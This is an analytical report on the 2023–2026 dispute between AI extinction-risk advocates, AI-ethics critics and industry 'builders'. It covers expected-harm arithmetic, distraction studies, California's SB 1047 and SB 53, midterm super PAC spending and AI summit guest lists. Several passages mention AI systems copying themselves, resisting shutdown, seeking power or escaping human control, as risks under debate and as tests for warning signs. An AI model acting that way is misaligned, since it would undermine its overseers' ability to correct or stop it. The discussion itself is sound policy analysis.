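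Häggström also thinks the two sides have a common opponent in accelerationists, who want as few obstacles as possible, while both sides want developers to take more care. In the version of his essay published in 2026, he attributes most of the perceived conflict to misunderstanding. The 2023 texts partly support him, since audits, liability and watermarks could serve both sides. But the main demands would not have helped the same people. The institute said its pause did not cover systems already on the market, so it would have left every "digital border wall" in place. Forcing companies to disclose their training data would not stop them from building a model that nobody can control.

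In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark over whether the risk of extinction is real. People who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about regulation.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose officials are ranking two harms. One is the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The other is certain: software that screens tenants will leave 500,000 people homeless, though it will kill none of them. The expected number of deaths from the first harm is the population multiplied by the probability:

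8,000,000,000 × 1% = 80,000,000

8,000,000,000 × 0.001% = 80,000

To compare deaths with homelessness, the officials need an exchange rate. Say they decide that five people losing their homes is as bad as one death. The certain harm then counts as 100,000 deaths. At a 1% chance of extinction, extinction ranks first by a factor of 800. At 0.001%, homelessness ranks first. The order flips at 0.00125%, or one chance in 80,000. With a rate of ten to one, homelessness counts as only 50,000 deaths and extinction ranks first at both probabilities. (A ranking of harms is still not a budget, which should also depend on how much of each harm the money could prevent.)

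Few people help estimate that probability. In one much-cited survey, machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction, which would mean 400 million expected deaths. The survey did not ask anyone to answer as a tenant, though doing so would not obviously have made the forecast more accurate. There is a stronger case for including tenants in decisions about the exchange rate and how much risk to accept, because machine learning expertise is of little use there. Scientists had already argued about who should make such decisions when assessing the dangers of physics experiments. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) objects to letting the personal standards of a few hand-picked scientists decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

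People who favour the lower figure have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that a tiny estimate is suspect when the argument behind it is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives 0.001%, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 5%. The overall risk is

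(99% × 0.001%) + (1% × 5%) ≈ 0.051%,

which is about 50 times the sceptic's figure and implies some 4 million expected deaths. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake. High estimates also suffer if the argument for them is weak, but they do not collapse in the same way. Someone who gives a 1% estimate and is only half sure of the reasoning still has at least 0.5%.

None of these sums account for who bears the harm. A 0.001% chance of extinction gives everyone on Earth the same one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Homelessness falls entirely on 500,000 people, who may all be poor and live in the same few cities. The total would be the same if those 500,000 were a random sample of the whole population. An assessor who thinks harm is worse when it falls on people who already have little has to add that judgement separately. The same 500,000 people also face the risk of extinction.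 If that risk is 1%, the expected number of deaths among them is 5,000, so a tenants' group might reasonably want officials to work on both problems.

### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

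Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the average change among people who read the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | First result | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
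| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Some of that many tests will pass by chance, so they applied a correction that makes each one harder to pass. The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction in the table. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the June figures suggests that any true fall in that study was smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The June study also had participants rate all the statements, whereas those in May rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome. Whatever they read, participants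 considered AI both more capable of causing immediate harm and more likely to cause it, compared with existential harm.

The article's title is stronger than these mixed results justify, though they do count against any large effect on public opinion. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's account, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Two other findings support this. Häggström cites a 2023 student survey by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethics problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction probably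 draw little public attention away from other concerns about AI.

### Money and lawmakers' time

The surveys do not test the most important part of the distraction argument, which is whether attention to extinction risk takes decision-makers' time away from present harms. A survey participant can express more worry about extinction without expressing less about biased software, but a committee that spends its only free afternoon on rogue AI cannot also spend it on welfare software. The attention that matters most here is that of a small number of legislators, officials and foundation staff, who may respond to a letter from famous scientists quite differently from the average survey participant. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of lobbying and news coverage.

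Funding records show no sudden collapse in support for AI ethics. Häggström cites a review of several indirect measures, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023. In August the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Gebru works, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But interest in all areas of AI was growing that year. Ethics groups could have received more than before but less than they would have without the extinction letters, and nobody has a comparison that would show whether this happened.

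The distraction argument may be weaker for philanthropy than for public research budgets. Donors who support safety research because they care about the far future might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics, and few would have funded a union of content moderators. Where that is true, their grants take little money from ethics work. A ministry, by contrast, may divide one sum between safety and ethics research.

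The claim that talk of extinction risk distracts from current harms is most plausible when it concerns lawmakers' time, but the evidence is mixed. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, said President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had adopted an existential risk approach. Yet the order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and job losses. Two days after it was issued, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Her speech came around the time of the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, whose narrow guest list drew an open letter of protest. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that many people applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but was uneasy that the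 speech still tied policy to "safe AI".

A speech or an order can cover both extinction risk and present harms by adding a paragraph. Enforcement needs staff, so a shortage of officials' time would show up there first. A proper test of whether the letters drew attention away from present harms would count hearings, officials' hours and investigations before and after the letters, and compare the counts with those from a field that had no such scare.

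### Who defines the risk

Others agreed that safety matters but thought people defined it too narrowly. In July 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, published the editorial "AI safety on whose terms?" in Science. Lazar's lab, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, summarises it as a case against a narrowly technical approach. Lazar and Nelson propose sociotechnical safety, which studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. A technical test might show that a tenant-screening model is accurate, while a sociotechnical one would also check whether a rejected applicant can find out why and appeal.

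Lazar also helped organise the workshop that November where Dylan Hadfield-Menell used the safety community's worry about incomplete goals to argue for wider participation. Valenzuela and Harding explain that when the proof he developed with Simon Zhuang is applied to a group of people, it implies, under mild assumptions, that those whom the designers leave out will eventually be worse off than before, not just miss the benefits. Audience members pointed out a weakness in the proof, which treats the various interests as independent. If tenants and landlords both want accurate records, a system built for landlords may protect tenants to some extent.

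Some people resist the wider definition. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who calls it absurd to use one term both for the survival of civilisation and for the number of women in headscarves in AI-generated pictures of mechanics. His example of a present harm is very mild, and the contrast would be less comfortable with a serious one, such as a wrongful arrest. Still, using one term for both has a drawback, because a company could point to its work on one kind of safety when asked about the other.

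A more searching criticism came from within the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call research on global catastrophes "vital" but argue that its methods are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm, for example by lending support to dangerous emergency measures. In the version published in 2024, they criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, whether or not humanity goes extinct. This definition relies on utilitarian and longtermist ethics and on transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to move beyond human limits. Cremer and Kemp say that most of humanity does not share the field's values, although its researchers claim to speak for humanity.

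The definition changes the result in the worked example. If officials count 8 trillion possible future people as well as the 8 billion alive today, a 0.001% risk of extinction means 80 million expected lives lost, the same as a 1% risk when they count only people alive today. With enough future people counted, even a tiny extinction risk would outrank any harm to half a million tenants, so the argument over probabilities hardly matters. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from which futures are desirable. They also want a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations.

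Defenders of longtermism answer that future people cannot vote or attend a consultation, so a process that includes only the living leaves out most of those affected. This is a fair problem for any theory of participation, but it does not show that longtermists are the right people to represent future generations. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes using it in public, because he thinks the possibility that AI will kill people alive today within years is reason enough to act. An assessment on that basis would count only the 8 billion people now living and avoid much of Cremer and Kemp's criticism.

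Cremer and Kemp said that some senior scholars had tried to prevent their paper's publication, largely for fear of offending the field's main funders. They said other colleagues agreed with them privately but did not want to be named. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, and at least one reader responded by publicly offering to fund more criticism. Such fear can discourage criticism even if no funder has ever punished a critic.

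Gebru and Torres go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), published in *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost anything a person can, to the twentieth-century eugenics tradition. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition persist among the people building AGI, and that those people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

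In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. They reproduced his remark that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than bias, but cut the end of the sentence, where he said that bias is happening now and needs urgent attention. Häggström does concede to Torres that the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and went on racing, as one would expect if talk of safety and the push to build were parts of the same project. One would also expect this of frightened competitors who do not trust one another to stop.

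The history of an idea may help explain why some people distrust those who warn that a machine might escape human control, and would not want them to assess the risk alone, but it cannot settle whether the machine might escape. The two sides are closer on what to build than the argument about eugenics suggests. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols. The pause letter called on laboratories to step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models" and make existing ones safer, and in October 2025 the institute published a statement against building superintelligence.

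## The fight between "doomers" and "builders" over AI laws and elections

In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (May 2024) wrote that the next few months would test whether the safety community could win popular support for its aims. The open letters of 2023 had done nothing to slow AI development. California's legislature was already debating a bill that would turn some of the community's concerns into legal duties. The conflict over the bill later spread to other states, Congress and the 2026 midterm elections.

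### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A developer of such a model had to:

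- write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down before starting to train it, a duty that Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes from the text;
- check before release whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million;
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

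The definition of critical harm settled much of the risk assessment in advance. Biased tenant screening could never meet that definition, however many people it kept out of a home.

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

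Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and so could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it was not based on empirical evidence.

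Many ethics researchers would recognise the complaint about high-risk settings. But the complaint about smaller models is a reason to add rules for them, and the veto left large models without rules too. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the bill groundbreaking and promised to continue.

### What passed later

Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. One of the group's leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report in June 2025 recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The Paypers (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) summarise the duties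 these laws impose.

| Bill | Main duties of the largest developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audits, liability for critical harms | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
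| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

By the time SB 53 passed, Wiener had dropped the shutdown duty, the audits and the special liability. The heaviest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which reassured start-ups. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In July 2025 the US Senate had also voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so states no longer had much reason to wait for Congress. These changes came within months of one another, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Illinois has since brought back the audits that Wiener dropped.

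The laws that passed require developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that companies are especially weak at defining how much risk they will tolerate.

### The builders' case and the safety side's replies

Marc Andreessen set out most of the builders' case in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. His most serious argument is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because people will die of diseases that a delayed system would have helped to cure. As an illustration, if AI could prevent one in twenty of the about 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would lead to 3 million deaths, or 0.0375% of the world's 8 billion people. The delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0375 percentage points.

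Safety advocates reply that few of the laws they have proposed would cause a delay like that. If a safety plan held up a model for one week, the same calculation would require it to reduce risk by only about one in 139,000. Builders worry that small rules accumulate. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution did enormous damage. Patients waiting for treatment are also affected, and builders have a point that people debating risk tend to forget them. But nobody on either side seems to have asked patients how much risk they would accept for faster cures.

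Builders also say that regulation protects incumbents. Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to those of American Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned for a ban on alcohol and bootleggers made money from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Capture is a real danger, since a legal department that costs a giant company 0.1% of its revenue could bankrupt a start-up. Safety advocates point out that Google, Meta and OpenAI all lobbied against SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill favoured them, and that its cost and revenue thresholds exempt small companies. The thresholds are less reassuring to a start-up that expects to grow past them.

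Builders say that open models, which anyone can download and modify, let universities, small firms and poorer countries use AI without permission from a few laboratories. In a June 2024 letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 100 young AI companies warned that the shutdown duty could amount to a ban on open models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the duty covered only models that developers "directly control" by the time of the veto. That limit met much of the objection. Safety researchers reply that open release is dangerous because nobody can recall an open model if it turns out to help people build weapons.

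Andreessen's last major argument is that predictions of catastrophe are unscientific. He asks what observation would prove them false. No one can test these predictions by experiment, which is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities. But the claim that advanced AI will be safe is equally untested, so the lack of an experiment does not justify assuming that the probability of catastrophe is close to zero. Safety researchers can also test for warning signs, such as whether a model can copy itself or resist being shut down. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was reasonable in this respect, but someone has to require companies to collect and share it.

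### A view that fits neither camp

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the assumption, shared by many in both camps, that AI will soon transform everything. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not imply that AI is trivial. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and spreading those products through society. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took roughly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In medicine and other risky fields, regulation and the need for testing slow adoption further.

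Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, and think people can keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can access. They agree with builders that governments should not restrict powerful models to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. But they also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are central to SB 53, and they take inequality, job losses and surveillance seriously. They call their approach resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of harm without having to predict which will occur.

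AI systems have become far more capable since the essay appeared, which tests part of its argument about adoption but does not refute it. A hospital may take years to approve a new tool, while an AI laboratory can use its latest model for its own research immediately. If AI progress inside laboratories speeds up further progress, slow adoption elsewhere offers less protection.

### Why informed people disagree

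The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the camps disagree because they have not listened to each other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

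Neither group changed its estimate much. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants mostly understood the opposing arguments by the end, so ignorance does not explain the gap. Short-term forecasts do not explain it either, since the groups expected fairly similar things by 2030. They differed about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction needs many things to go wrong. The concerned group thought this history would be a poor guide once something more intelligent than people arrived.

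One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Legislators may therefore have to wait a long time for evidence to bring the two sides together.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. This suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. However, there were only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the figures don't show what experts in general believe.

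The two estimates for 2100 also lead to different views of regulation. In the earlier example, a year's delay was worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.0375 percentage points. That is nearly a third of the risk if the risk is 0.12%, but only about one part in 500 if it is 20%.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they broadly saw AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that might escape control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and avoid being switched off, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This fits the safety side's complaint that sceptics have not engaged with its arguments,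 although the same pattern would appear if people who find a theory unconvincing read little about it. Eight weeks of reading changed little in the forecasters' debate.

The institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of more than 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. In results published in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to rank by 2040 with the most important technologies of a century, such as electricity. Even an effect that large is compatible with *AI as Normal Technology*.

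Some past forecasts underestimated AI progress, which counts against the sceptics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Yet the tournament showed no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so identifying the better forecasters can't settle the larger dispute over that risk.

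### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Both camps also tried to influence who would write the next laws, mostly through super PACs. These American political committees may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network on the builders' side, launched in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

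Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and depends heavily on money from Anthropic. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the company's gifts to an associated nonprofit at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive personally gave $1 million to the network. People who profit from AI therefore paid for much of both campaigns in the main contest over AI regulation.

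Published totals differ because they count different things.

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors |
| Stan | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats |
| Gage | $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs in official filings up to 6 November |
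| Sledge | $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries |

The first total comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and includes money that never reached a campaign. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that Gage relies on a database that copies new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours. The filings can obscure who is being paid. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

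By Gage's total, builders' committees spent $27.9 million, while those that favour more regulation spent $44.4 million. The side favouring regulation also spent more in the most expensive AI contest, a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Builders had opposed Bores because they disliked the act, but Lasher did not disagree with him about it.

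Both networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive races in November and lost all of them. The biggest was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews beat the Republican she called "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending there range from $3.2 million in Gage's official figures to $4.8 million in Stan's.

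The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Wiener, who is going to Congress, while four of the five Republicans Gage lists lost. These results are weak evidence about the appeal of AI safety, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won both chambers. Outside the safe seats, Gage names 13 candidates backed by one network or the other. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of them. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future won and a Republican backed by Public First lost.

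A third set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists, tried to make the industry's money a liability for candidates who took it. Two of their committees claimed to have defeated all eleven of their targets, but both counted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so only ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans, and their party's terrible year nationally helps explain their defeats, but not that of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

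The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's money drowns out ordinary Americans. The November results seem to weaken that argument, but money can also have influence without deciding elections. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) says that committees also give modest sums to near-certain winners, to buy or reward loyalty and improve their own win rates. About $170 million of the $250 million in that title was cryptocurrency money. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White adds that much of the cryptocurrency committees' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. These totals would not capture a legislator quietly dropping a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was.

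### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much stricter than any state measure. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason argued in November that the list of precursors is broad enough to make some of today's AI illegal. If so, the builders' objection about delay applies to this bill in a way that it did not apply to SB 1047.

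The bill also sets the acceptable risk from superintelligence at zero, whereas the state laws let companies decide what is acceptable. Supporters can defend this with the concerned forecasters' estimate of 20%, but giving up the benefits would be hard to justify at the sceptics' 0.12%. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). But in November he made a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, the priority for the next Congress. Even with Democratic majorities, a ban would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

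Sanders and Casar are both on the labour left, and their bill addresses the safety community's central fear. That combination is hard to place in a contest between Silicon Valley pessimists and optimists, though the sponsors' politics do not mean that workers wrote the bill.

### Unions, workers and community groups

None of SB 1047's three sponsors was a union or an organisation of people whom AI had already harmed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign the bill, The Verge reported in September 2024, but only after the legislature had finalised the text. Newsom vetoed it. He said he would work on a replacement with legislators, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics. He did not name unions or community groups, and the advisers he chose were academics.

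In 2025 California's labour federation sponsored its own bill, SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to tell workers when they used such tools. Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and called SB 7's requirements too broad. The contrast does not clearly support the distraction argument, because the bills also differed in cost. SB 53 affects a few very large developers, while SB 7 would have applied to employers across the state, so business groups had more reason to fight it. The unions took part fully in the dispute, so their defeat is not an example of being left out.

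Workers had a larger part in the election. According to Gage, Guardrails Alliance, one of the two populist committees, draws on AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that it targeted candidates of both parties in competitive districts. Community groups joined a separate campaign asking politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 supporting organisations, including Make the Road, which organises immigrants and working-class people, and the Latino group Mijente. In Gage's account, AI ethics researchers had no political committee.

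Spending trackers that sort committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" make the pro-safety coalition look more united than it is. Gage points out that the "pro-safety" label covers both Anthropic's allies and the teachers' unions, even though the unions care mainly about who controls AI and might oppose a safety law that left Anthropic in control. A two-sided account also gives the safety community credit for other people's votes.

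People living near proposed data centres had the most direct power in November through binding votes, which rank far above consultation on Arnstein's ladder. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Edgewater in Florida put a ban in its city charter, and Perry in Ohio imposed financial and operating limits on large operators seeking tax breaks. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Andrews promised in her victory speech that decisions would be "made by the people who live in our communities".

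The vote was also about land. Residents could reject a data center, but they had no say over what its computers would do, and the company could still build in a town that did not hold a vote. Data workers in Nairobi who label material for American models could not vote in any of these contests.

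## Who was invited to the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and 27 other governments took part, including Kenya's. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The summits' declarations are not binding, but the summits are among the few occasions when heads of government meet the heads of AI companies, and the host decides who else is invited.

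The comparison below draws on the hosts' documents and two briefings from CSIS, a Washington think tank: *The AI Seoul Summit* and *France's AI Action Summit*. For New Delhi, it also uses *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* by Alanoca and Okolo (2026) and *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* by Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026).

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
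|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 150 people, by invitation | 50 governments and organisations | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | 600,000 recorded participants |
| Who set the agenda | The UK | South Korea and the UK | France and India, with a steering committee of some 30 countries and institutions | India, with working groups |
| Closed sessions | All, with a still smaller group on day two | Leaders' session, held online for a limited number | Leaders' meeting on day two | Day four, when the prime minister and chief executives spoke |
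| Main risks discussed | Misuse and loss of control, with one session on bias, elections and inequality | The same, plus jobs, energy and misinformation | Effects on work, the environment and the digital divide | Language, culture, bias, online safety and jobs |
| What governments agreed | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, and a plan to test models before release | A declaration by 10 countries and the EU, and a wider statement on severe risks | A declaration by 61 countries and blocs, without the US or UK | A voluntary declaration by more than 90 countries, including the US and China |

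### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The British government gave its reasons in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public. It limited the meeting to around 100 people to keep the discussion "small and focused", and limited the subject mainly to the most capable models. It chose two risks: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It thought existing international bodies and national lawmakers should deal with other problems AI could cause, such as spreading bias or destroying jobs.

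UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported more practical reasons from Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit. He said that Bletchley Park is a small venue and that companies would get places only if they were "building the most powerful models", so that others could scrutinise them.

The UK government also consulted people who would not be at the summit. According to its summary, it and its partners held 24 events, and hundreds of people took part. Participants mentioned deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs, and some wanted citizens involved in judging the risks. But the timing limited what they could change. The government had promised that four official workshops would feed directly into its planning, but it published the summit programme on 16 October, before two of them had taken place. It had settled the summit's objectives in early September.

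On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over AI, coordinated it with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions have 5.5 million members. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had been "marginalised", and called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks. The harms they listed included losing a job because of an algorithm and being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. They wanted affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table".

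Readers can check part of this complaint against the UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley. The table counts organisations rather than people, both on that list and on the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list. The Bletchley list omits the British government.

| Type of organisation | Bletchley Park | Share | Seoul | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 | 23% | 20 | 40% |
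| International bodies | 7 | 6% | 3 | 6% |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% | 9 | 18% |
| Industry | 40 | 33% | 18 | 36% |
| Total | 120 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

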